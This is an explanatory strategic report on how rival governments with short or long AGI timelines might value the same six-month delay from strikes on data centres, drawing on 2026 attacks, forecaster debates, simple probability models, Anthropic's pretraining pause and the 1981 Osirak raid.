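# How rivals who disagree about when AGI will arrive value the same delay differently

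## Attacks meant to delay a rival's AI, and why forecasts matter

States that compete in artificial intelligence (AI) can try to slow each other down by bombing or sabotaging the places where a rival builds its AI systems, or by cutting off supplies the rival needs. Such measures would seldom end a large national programme, but they delay it, and governments can disagree sharply about how much the delay matters.

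Suppose one state fires missiles at the largest site where a rival trains its AI models. Few people die, and engineers expect to have the site running again in six months. The attacking government calls the strike limited, and may well believe it. If the rival government's advisers expect the most important advances in AI to take another fifteen years, they will see damage to an expensive facility and a minor delay. If they expect those advances within a year, they may conclude that the strike has decided which country makes them first, and recommend a response proportionate to that loss.

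The advance at issue is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers set the threshold for AGI differently, which matters when they forecast its arrival. Transformative AI is a looser term for AI that changes the economy or the balance of power on a very large scale, whatever its exact abilities. A government that fears a rival has reason to watch for transformative AI even when AGI seems distant, because a system that could break into any computer network might upset the military balance despite being poor at many other tasks.

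A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. It is most useful as a range of dates with probabilities, because a single date doesn't show how likely an early arrival is. People with short timelines expect AGI within a few years, while those with long timelines expect it to take a decade or more.

An imposed delay is the amount of time by which one state, the attacker, sets back the AI programme of another, the target, through attack, sabotage or denial of supplies. How much a delay matters depends partly on the lead, which is how far ahead one programme is, in time, of another in reaching the same capability. If the target in the example was four months ahead, a true delay of six months would put it two months behind, provided the attacker's own programme kept its pace.

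An attack meant to delay a rival's AI is preventive: it aims to stop or slow a future gain in power before any threat is immediate. Strategists distinguish this from a pre-emptive attack, which a state launches because it believes the enemy is about to strike. Timelines can blur the distinction. A government that expects its rival to have AGI by next spring may regard its own strike as close to pre-emptive, while the target, which thinks AGI is years away, sees unprovoked aggression. Some strategists propose using the threat of such attacks as a deterrent, in a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

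### Data centres as targets in 2026

Data centres, the buildings full of servers that store data and run AI models, were repeatedly attacked in 2026, so the physical half of the example is no longer hypothetical. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), a survey by the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), gives a conservative count of 27 attacks by 17 October, and more followed.

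In March, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two data centres of Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, as Connor Martin recounts in *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations, October). Outside observers have interpreted Iran's motives in two ways. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report published in Egypt Independent, describes the strikes, along with Iran's attacks on refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions, as part of a strategy of answering military might with economic pain. *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), in Responsible Statecraft, puts more weight on Washington's decision to have the Gulf sites serve its military as well as civilian customers.

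Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centres in September. By 8 October it had damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) reports the official military reason, which was that two companies' data centres in Kyiv had supplied the Ukrainian armed forces with high-speed internet. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, assessed that the Kremlin had the wider aim of weakening Ukraine's economy after setbacks on the battlefield, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure*.

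Ukraine answered in October with drone strikes on three data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Yandex reported that its site at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, halted completely, the one near Vladimir went offline, and the one in the Kaluga region lost part of its infrastructure (Benson, 2026, *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*). President Volodymyr Zelensky described the campaign as retaliation, telling reporters, "We always respond in kind" (Hyatt, 2026, *'We always respond in kind'*). Benson also describes the strikes as part of a broader Ukrainian effort to damage Russia's economy. Days later Ukraine hit an unfinished data centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Attacking an unfinished site takes away future capacity, which makes it closer to an imposed delay, though a country's largest bank is also an obvious economic target.

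One report gives slowing Russian AI as a motive for Ukraine's strikes. *Ukraine's Drone Strikes on Yandex Data Centers Disrupt Russia's Digital Core* (Rivera, 2026) states that Kyiv described the attacks as a calculated effort to dismantle Russian AI infrastructure and raise the economic cost of the war. The report appeared on CubaHeadlines, a small outlet far from the events, and it fits poorly with what Zelensky said in public. Still, the claim is not absurd, because the Yandex sites held the company's three supercomputers and Zelensky told reporters that he could not share all the details. The strikes are therefore strong evidence that armed forces now treat data centres as targets, but only weak evidence that any state has yet hit one to delay a rival's AI.

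Martin expects the Yandex strikes to have minimal effect on the global race for frontier AI, because a Kremlin-aligned university estimates that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. The site closest to the example is Stargate UAE, an AI campus in the Emirates that was first planned to cover ten square miles. Iran has so far only threatened it, but the project is now reportedly under review, so the danger of attack may be enough to delay a programme.

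All these strikes took place in open wars, but an attack meant to slow a rival's AI might well come in peacetime. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, the historian O'Brien (2026) expects attacks on data centres in conflicts short of war too. The attempt to set fire to a data centre in Vilnius on 18 October may be a small example. CEOBS notes claims that Russia commissioned the arson, although the likelier target was equipment for the Starlink satellite network.

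### What a strike costs an AI programme

A missile affects each part of a frontier AI programme differently. Such a programme, which trains models at or near the limit of what anyone can build, needs specialised chips, a great deal of electricity to run them, and data centres to house, connect and cool them. It also needs researchers and engineers, and its model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned in training.

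The buildings are the easiest to hit. Martin points out that data centres are hard to defend because they are large and immobile, and hard to replace because they take so much money and labour to build. The computing work inside them is easier to move. Antoniuk's *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (2026) reports that Yandex moved workloads to its other sites after the Sasovo strike. Connectivity on its network still fell to around 70% of normal, and the company warned that customers might have trouble creating new resources in its cloud. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes one damaged data centre in Kyiv whose owner kept every service running from backup sites, and another that had to shut down, taking several television channels off the air.

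Moving a frontier training run to other machines is harder than moving a website. The run uses many thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so a programme that loses its cluster needs another of similar size with spare capacity, which it might rent. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in August 2026 that about a third of the computing capacity coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic, some of it built by other companies and rented out. A target with a large domestic market for computing could pay for replacement capacity and resume training, or its government could requisition the machines, displacing whoever was using them.

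Engineers can copy a model's weights like any other files. After an attack, a developer with a recent copy in another city loses only the training done since that copy was made, but a developer without one may lose the model. Both outcomes occurred with ordinary data after the Gulf strikes. In September AWS concluded that it could not restore data that customers had kept only at two of the damaged sites. Most customers had already recovered elsewhere from backups or surviving copies.

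An attack causes a longer delay if it destroys chips that are hard to replace. Yandex's supercomputers run on Nvidia A100s, American-designed processors that Russia cannot easily replace, so the loss may outlast any repair to the buildings. China and the United States each have different access to chips and different bottlenecks. Recovery also depends on staff. Engineers who survive a strike can rebuild what they built before, but Russia lost many of its engineers to emigration after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and a programme short of experienced people will recover slowly whatever equipment it can buy.

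For all these reasons, the time a site is out of action can differ from the delay to the programme. A six-month shutdown might delay a well-prepared programme by a few weeks, and one with no spare chips or backups by well over six months. The target knows roughly how much spare capacity it has, but the attacker has to guess, so the two governments may disagree about the length of the delay even before they consider how much it matters.

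### How far forecasts differ

Even if they agreed on the length of the delay, they could still hold very different timelines, because well-informed people do. On 27 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which means Erdil thinks it is equally likely to happen before or after then.

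Their dispute stems from different views of how far AI can speed up AI research without more hardware. They discussed a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems find ways to get more out of a fixed stock of chips, which produces better systems, and the loop continues for a long time before it fizzles out. Erdil said the result could be something like ten years of progress in six months. The six-month shutdown in the example would be a catastrophe for the target if it came during such a period. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to expect a software-only singularity and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

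A third forecast is more alarming than either. Dwarkesh Patel summarizes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as giving a one-in-three chance that within a year there could be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, if nobody slows development (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Superintelligence usually means AI well beyond the best human experts.

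These forecasts differ partly because they are about different events, so comparing 2027 with 2040 exaggerates the disagreement. Kokotajlo's 2027 is a date for automating one profession. Erdil's 2040 is a date for "full automation", which presumably includes physical work, while AGI covers only cognitive tasks. Erdil still expects progress soon, including AI by next year that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Christiano's milestone is about power, and a system might reach it before or after it could do most people's jobs.

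The only question both debaters answered was how likely a rapid, software-driven takeoff is in the next few years. Kokotajlo put the odds at better than even, and Erdil put them at one in five at most. According to Patel, they agreed that the difference wasn't huge, because either figure is high enough that society needs a plan. But the same difference could be decisive for a government considering whether to retaliate for a strike. Officials in Washington and Beijing may not share either debater's views.

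Timelines can also shift quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published two weeks before the debate, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

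The main reason was progress in mathematics, where models had gone in about three years from unreliable arithmetic to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in the subject. Patel acknowledges the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions or founding new fields, but replies that AI research depends less on such originality. A laboratory mainly wants to know which of many possible changes make training cheaper or models better, and it can test them.

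Whether or not that reply holds, Patel says the change of mind happened within the previous three months, which is half as long as the repairs take in the example. If a target's advisers revised their timelines that quickly, the target could at first judge the strike minor, then decide it was ruinous before the site was running again.

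## What six months of delay is worth under different forecasts

Six months is a large part of the time left before AGI on some forecasts and almost none of it on others. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers that assume very different dates for AGI's arrival. RAND, an American research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre for international affairs at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers to examine how a race to AGI might affect international stability.

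Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The political scientist Karl Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s. Sarah Kreps, another political scientist, assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years off, though systems with some of its properties might come sooner. Counting from the end of September 2025, a six-month delay was about 22% of the 27 months left in Brundage's forecast. It was at most 12% of the time left in Mueller's and 2 to 3% in Kreps's.

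The contributors made these assumptions in 2025 and may since have changed them. The assumptions were also partly about different things, because the editors let each contributor define AGI. Mueller's definition requires a system that can improve itself, while Brundage took no position on robotics. Even if the dates have not changed, six months is now a larger share of the time left. In early December 2026, Brundage's deadline is less than 13 months away, so six months is nearly half of the remaining time. For Kreps it is still only 2 to 4%.

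However, a delay's share of the time left is a poor guide to who wins, because the size of the lead matters more. If a rival is certain to lead by four months, a delay that actually sets it back six months puts it behind, whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2047. The arrival date matters because leads are uncertain, and a government that expects AGI in twelve years knows much less about who will be ahead than one that expects it next year.

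### How an uncertain lead changes the value of a strike

A simple model of this report's own, with illustrative numbers, shows how much this uncertainty can matter. The target's final lead is how long before the attacker it reaches AGI, and it is negative if the attacker gets there first. Without a strike, both governments expect the lead to be four months on average, and they expect a strike to reduce it by six months. They disagree only about how far the final lead might be from the average.

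Suppose the lead follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 4 months and a standard deviation of *s* months, so about two-thirds of outcomes lie within *s* months of the mean. The target's chance of being first is the probability that the lead is above zero. This is Φ(4/*s*) before the strike and Φ(−2/*s*) after it, where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *x*.

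A government that expects AGI in about a year might set the spread at 2 months, because little time is left for the order to change. It would then estimate that the strike cuts the target's chance of being first from 98% to 16%. A government that expects AGI in about twelve years might set the spread at 24 months, and would estimate that the same strike cuts the chance only from 57% to 47%.

| Spread of the final lead | Target's chance of being first, before the strike | After the strike | Fall in percentage points |
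|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 98% | 16% | 82 |
| 6 months | 75% | 37% | 38 |
| 12 months | 63% | 43% | 20 |
| 24 months | 57% | 47% | 10 |

So two governments could agree on the damage and the current balance between their programmes, yet their estimates of how much the strike changed the target's chances could differ eightfold.

That gap depends on how quickly uncertainty grows. The jump from 2 months to 24 is reasonable if one country will be consistently faster than the other and nobody yet knows which. Each year adds to the same side's lead, so the spread grows in proportion to time. If the lead instead drifts up and down at random, good years partly cancel bad ones, and the spread grows only with the square root of time. Over twelve years it would reach just under 7 months, and the strike would cut the target's chance from 72% to 39%. A government with long timelines would then have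 good reason to take the attack seriously.

The result also depends on how the delay compares with the lead. If the target is a year ahead and AGI is near, with a spread of 2 months, the target is still almost certain to win after a six-month delay. With a spread of 24 months, the same delay cuts its chance of winning from 69% to 60%, so the government with the longer timeline sees the greater loss. That government also sees the greater loss if the target is already four months behind, because a government that expects AGI next year would give the target only a 2% chance even without the delay. Short timelines make a delay look decisive mainly when the race is close enough for the delay to change who is ahead.

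### A check with breakthroughs instead of leads

The first model assumes that progress accumulates, so one side can be measurably ahead. Suppose instead that AGI requires a discovery that either side might make at any time. Both programmes have the same constant rate of discovery, λ, and earlier work brings neither any closer. A strike halts one of them for a time *d*.

The other programme makes the discovery during the halt with probability 1 − e^(−λ*d*). If it doesn't, each programme again has an even chance of being first. The strike therefore lowers the halted programme's chance of being first from ½ to ½e^(−λ*d*), a reduction of ½(1 − e^(−λ*d*)).

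A six-month halt causes a loss of 8 percentage points if each programme, working alone, has an even chance of succeeding within two years, and 1.2 points if it has an even chance of succeeding within fourteen.

Shorter timelines also make the delay more valuable in this model, by a similar factor, but the losses are far smaller because neither side has a lead for the strike to overturn. When the halted programme restarts, it is level with its rival again and has lost only the chance of making the discovery during those six months. Since its chance of winning started at 50%, even a permanent halt could lower it by no more than 50 percentage points.

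Which model fits better depends on how people expect AGI to arrive. Brundage based the 2027 forecast on accumulation. Developers had found that the most effective way to build AI was to train large neural networks on more data with more computing power, and that they had plenty of room to go further by training models through trial and error on harder problems. If progress accumulates this way, a programme can be months ahead, and a strike can erase that lead. Someone who thinks current methods will stall before AGI should give more weight to the second model.

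That person will probably have long timelines as well, which widens the disagreement. A government that expects current methods to produce AGI next year would put the target's loss at about 82 points, while a government that expects to wait fourteen years for a breakthrough would put it at about 1 point.

### How much of the delay the target can recover

Both models treat the six months as permanently lost, but a target may recover some of that time, depending on what the strike interrupted. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities for a leading laboratory that stops doing larger training runs and later resumes. It may catch up with the curve it would have followed without the pause, or it may resume at its old pace, in which case the delay equals the length of the pause. The post concludes that the truth is probably somewhere in between, though its author doesn't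 know where.

Catching up takes time, so a target recovers more of the delay if AGI is further away. Suppose, again for illustration, that the target makes up half of the lost time that remains every two years. If AGI is a year away, about 4.2 of the six months are still lost when it arrives, and with a spread of 2 months the target's chance of winning falls from 98% to 45%. If AGI is twelve years away, only about three days are still lost, and with a spread of 24 months the target's chance falls by less than a fifth of a percentage point. A government with long timelines may therefore dismiss the strike both because it expects the damage to fade and because it is unsure who will win.

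How fast a target recovers depends heavily on its access to chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of AI chips takes very roughly half a year, while a developer can reserve enough cloud capacity for a smaller run within days. If the strike destroys a frontier cluster and the target cannot rent another, buying replacement chips could take most of the six months, not counting installation.

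Lost computing power can also slow the research that makes training more efficient. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this using the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can reliably complete, measured by how long they take a person. In the model, the time horizon grows with more computing power and better algorithms, and researchers need computing power for the experiments that improve the algorithms. Halving the growth of computing power therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. A target whose computing power grew at half its usual rate for a year would end that year six months behind its old trend.

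The authors acknowledge that their assumption is disputable and that it rules out a software-only singularity, the self-sustaining loop on which Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed. Someone who expects such a loop should worry less about a strike that delays deliveries of new chips, since the loop can run on a fixed stock. That reasoning doesn't apply to a strike that destroys existing chips, because the AI systems doing the research would have fewer to run on.

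Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage over China is about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a research lead of a few months. As AI systems take over more of the research, whoever has more computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel. If that is right, the United States could make up lost months faster than China could, and a six-month delay would tend to hurt China more. Parrack also considers how the advantage might fail. For example, China might pool its computing power when American companies could not, or export controls might break down.

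A country with several leading companies has another form of protection. Suppose the strike hits only the country's best company, and a second company there is two months behind. The country then loses at most two months of its lead. In the first model with short timelines, its chance of being first drops from 98% to 84% rather than to 16%. This protection works only if the second company uses different buildings and the attacker doesn't strike them.

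### How much being first matters

A fall in the target's chance of being first harms it only in proportion to what being first is worth. The advocates whose claims Mueller summarizes suggest that AGI could provide cyber and military power that no other state can resist, defences against a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. A government that believed even half of this would make large sacrifices to avoid coming second.

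James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same volume, thinks a country gains much less from reaching AGI first if its rival has nuclear weapons. AGI would not enable a reliable disarming strike, because the attacker could not test such a complex operation in the real world and the defender could respond with decoys, unpredictable movements and systems disconnected from any network. It would not provide a perfect defence either. A state that came second could therefore still respond to threats over vital matters by risking nuclear war. Fearon adds that even brilliant military ideas need engineering, production and training before anyone can use them.

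Another reason to discount the prize, according to Mueller, is that a country may do well by coming second. China's leaders might be content to let the Americans build AGI first, expecting to steal or copy it and use it better. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private laboratory. If so, an attack on American AI would damage research China hoped to benefit from, and a strike on China's own largest site might trouble Beijing less than the short-timeline model implies.

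Differences in how much governments value being first can outweigh differences in their timelines. Suppose one government expects AGI to bring lasting dominance and values being first at 100 units, while a second agrees with Fearon and values it at 5. If the second has short timelines and a delay lowers its chance of being first by 82 percentage points, it loses about 4 units. If the first has long timelines and the same delay lowers its chance by 10 points, it loses 10 units. The first government would then have more reason to retaliate, even though it expects AGI later.

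The value of a delay also depends on how long the winner stays ahead. If the second country reached AGI with the same capabilities two months later, the first would seldom have enough time to exploit its lead. But if AI research had sped up as much as Erdil considers possible, with ten years of progress in six months, those two months would contain more than three years of progress at today's pace. A government with short timelines often expects that kind of acceleration too, so it may care a lot about a small lead. It could still be right about the timelines and wrong about the acceleration, or the reverse.

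### Anthropic's six-week delay

A delay at one stage of development may postpone the finish by much less time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an example in November 2026, although the delay was self-imposed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text and other data. During post-training, which follows, developers improve the model's reasoning and shape its behaviour.

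In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes stopping AI development, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, but wants to slow it enough to manage the risks. His paragraph on Anthropic's delay, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, says it will last at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its models, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. No incident prompted the delay. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports that the company may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

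Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and seldom more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. Six weeks is substantial compared with those leads. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project a day later, Lifland (2026) estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thought this slightly too low.

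Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, makes such estimates by simulation. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, and accounts for how much AI speeds up its own development. The modellers are unsure of many inputs, so they use ranges of values and get a wide range of dates. Half of the simulated delays are longer than the median delay and half are shorter.

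Much of the result depends on the assumption that Anthropic's other research continues during the pause. Its staff can keep improving existing models through post-training and looking for better algorithms to use when pretraining starts. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) explain why that might be enough in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, which discusses a related proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to limit how well companies may train models to predict text. They think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also point out that improvements to algorithms would accumulate under the limit, so a company that later broke or outlived it could use them all at once and return to something close to its original trend.

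The group also expects AI to automate AI research soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all of them forecast a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human team without any AI. Before the forecast, the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. The forecasters took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and discarded the simulations that didn't match. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, although some other methods pointed to late 2027 or 2028. If February is anywhere near right, a model whose pretraining began in November would have had little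 time to contribute anyway.

The figure of 2 to 3 days is therefore only as reliable as the model, whose recent record is mixed. Less than three months before METR's estimate, even the most aggressive version of the forecast gave AI less than a 4% chance of speeding up progress that much by November 2026. The forecasters have not worked out why it was wrong. It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the following weeks on post-training anyway.

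Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in the AI Futures Project's model. A 14-day wait postponed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The total delay can exceed the length of a single wait because the wait applies to each new model. Gould and Bostock still consider 126 days short, and explain that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

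In simulations from the same family, losing six weeks from one pretraining run delayed the finish by about 6% of that time, while losing two weeks from every research cycle delayed it by more than 250%. The comparison is rough, because one figure measures the delay in reaching dangerous capabilities and the other the delay in reaching superintelligence. But it suggests that an attacker who wants to slow a rival should care more about which work stops than about how long a site is closed.

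Suppose a strike stopped one pretraining run for six months and affected nothing else. If the delay at the finish grew in the same proportion as for Anthropic, the target would finish about 9 to 13 days later. In the first model, with a spread of 2 months, its chance of being first would fall from 98% to 96 or 97%. This probably understates the damage, because so long a gap would also delay later models, but it is far from a fall to 16%.

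A missile strike would usually do broader damage. Anthropic kept its chips and researchers, but a strike on a target's largest site would also deprive it of computing power for experiments and post-training. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of a company's computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay the period of rapid, AI-driven progress by a year. In their example, such research uses 64% of the company's computing power before the limit. An attack that removed a similar share of research capacity, and kept the target from replacing it, could cause a delay much longer than the time repairs would take.

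An outside government would find it hard to tell these cases apart. It could see from satellite images that a building was dark, and it might learn that a training run had stopped, but it would be less likely to know how the engineers were using their remaining chips. Amodei and Lifland both expect very powerful AI soon and know the industry well, yet one describes six weeks of delay as substantial and the other calculates that it amounts to a few days. Two rival governments with identical timelines could disagree just as widely.

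### When the attacker and the target have different timelines

Mueller argues that for deterrence the actual pace of AI matters less than what decision-makers believe about it. An attacker deciding whether to strike needs to know the target's beliefs as well as its own, because the target's beliefs will shape the response. The attacker can easily assume that the target shares its beliefs. Each of the four pairings of short and long timelines makes a different mistake likely. The numbers below come from the first model, with a four-month lead and a true delay of six months.

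If both sides have short timelines, they agree that the strike was meant to decide the race. The attacker cannot convincingly describe it as limited, however few people it killed. Retaliation can't bring back the target's lost months, but it can restore the balance by delaying the attacker by six months too, and the target has to act before the attacker reaches AGI. The attacker's most likely mistake is to consider only the lost months and assume that the target will accept defeat. It might expect a pause for diplomacy and instead face strikes on its own data centres within days.

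When both rivals expect AGI to be far off, each sees a six-month delay as a modest change in a distant and uncertain contest. The target of an attack that slows its AI may then doubt that delay was the real purpose and suspect a motive related to trade or territory. That could lead it to retaliate over the wrong issue. Both sides may also come to tolerate such attacks as a form of pressure. If new evidence then convinced one of them that AGI was a year away, it might continue attacks that the other still considered routine, or suddenly treat the next attack against it as an act of war.

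If an attacker has short timelines and its target has long ones, the attacker may think it has cut the target's chance of being first by 82 percentage points, while the target sees a loss of 10. Expecting a furious response, the attacker might put its forces on alert or strike again to forestall it. The target, which was planning a protest and perhaps some sanctions, would find this out of proportion to one damaged building and might conclude that the first strike was the start of an invasion. If the target instead responds mildly because it considers the attack unimportant, the attacker may infer that the target is too weak or frightened to do more, and attack again.

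The most dangerous pairing is probably an attacker with long timelines and a target with short ones. The attacker might choose to strike a data centre because this seems a restrained way to send a message, with few casualties and repairs that take only months. It estimates that the strike has lowered the target's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, in a race that won't end for years. The target believes that it was almost certain to win next year and now has a 16% chance. If the target responds in proportion to that loss, the response will seem wildly excessive to the attacker, which may decide that the target had wanted a war all along.

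## Strikes on nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the best-documented cases in which one state tried to delay another. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, a computer worm damaged Iranian equipment around 2009, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Officials and historians still disagree about how much delay each attack caused, even though much of what a bomb requires can be weighed and counted.

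A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, usually the hardest part to obtain. One kind is plutonium, which forms in uranium inside a reactor. The other is highly enriched uranium, which engineers commonly make in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that concentrate the isotope uranium-235. Israel feared that Iraq's reactor would supply plutonium, while Iran's programme relied on centrifuges.

### How close Iraq was to a bomb in 1981

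France agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor, which became known as Osirak. The political scientist Dan Reiter writes in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005) that the Iraqis had wanted a different design that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the French purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. In April 1979 Israeli agents set off explosions at a plant near Toulouse, damaging the reactor cores before they could reach Iraq. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had operated.

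Israel called the raid self-defence and claimed that Iraq was on the brink of being able to make nuclear weapons. France replied that the reactor's design and the precautions around it ruled out its use for weapons, as Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* recounts. Part of the disagreement was about how much plutonium the reactor could make in a year, and Reiter collects estimates of this that differ by a factor of eight.

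| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | About 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | About 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq, in late 1979 | About 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA | About 1 kg | 5 years |

The times in the last column follow from the estimates. They are minimums, because 5 kg is enough only for the most sophisticated kind of bomb, which the Iraqis may not have been able to build. The US Congressional Research Service was more sceptical still, and thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

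According to a declassified assessment from before the strike, held by the National Security Archive, Iraq's only hope of getting a bomb before the mid-to-late 1980s was to divert the highly enriched uranium that France was due to supply as reactor fuel, or to acquire fissile material abroad. France sent about 12 kg of this fuel in 1980, roughly half of what analysts now count as enough for one bomb. Six months after the raid, France decided that any future fuel would be of a new type that is useless in a bomb.

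Reiter argues that Iraq could not have made a bomb's worth of plutonium at Osirak without getting caught. Diverting enough for one weapon would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive uranium rods, in a building where French technicians worked every day. It would also have used more fuel than normal research did. France would have noticed and could have stopped deliveries, which would have ended the effort.

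The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Critics of its inspections pointed out that Iraq had already shut the agency out for a few months in 1980. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed on site throughout, and that the IAEA accounted for all the fuel afterwards. Any estimate of the time Israel gained by bombing Osirak therefore depends heavily on a political judgement about whether France would have acted on what its technicians saw.

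### What Iraq did next

Israel claimed that the raid had set Iraq back by at least a decade (Fields, *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*). In 2002 Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. The US State Department's intelligence branch, by contrast, had judged the setback temporary. It thought the raid might have done more harm than good, because it expected Iraq to spend years evading inspectors and pursuing weapons in secret. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes that assessment as accurate.

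In September 1981, three months after the raid, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom the regime had imprisoned since 1979. According to Reiter, Saddam told Jafar that Iraq could not hold off Israel in future without a deterrent, and that the goal was now to build a bomb in secret. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty on Jafar's advice, so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was a ruin while work on the bomb continued elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their new buildings.

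Reiter reports that Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Findings after the 1991 Gulf War roughly match the later figures. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, the inspector David Kay estimated that the programme had employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and estimates of its total value later doubled from about $5 billion. +972 Magazine's *Don’t believe Bibi* quotes a lower figure of 5,000 people from the journalist Bob Woodward, which would still be more than a tenfold increase on 400.

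*Revisiting Osirak*, by the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), draws on new Iraqi sources and concludes that the raid had mixed effects. The raid triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but it also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. If there was no weapons programme in 1981, Reiter's 400 scientists were presumably doing general nuclear research, and the change was even greater than it looks from the numbers. Her Belfer Center policy brief from the same year, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq had meant to use Osirak to gain experience it would need if it later acquired a reactor better suited to making plutonium.

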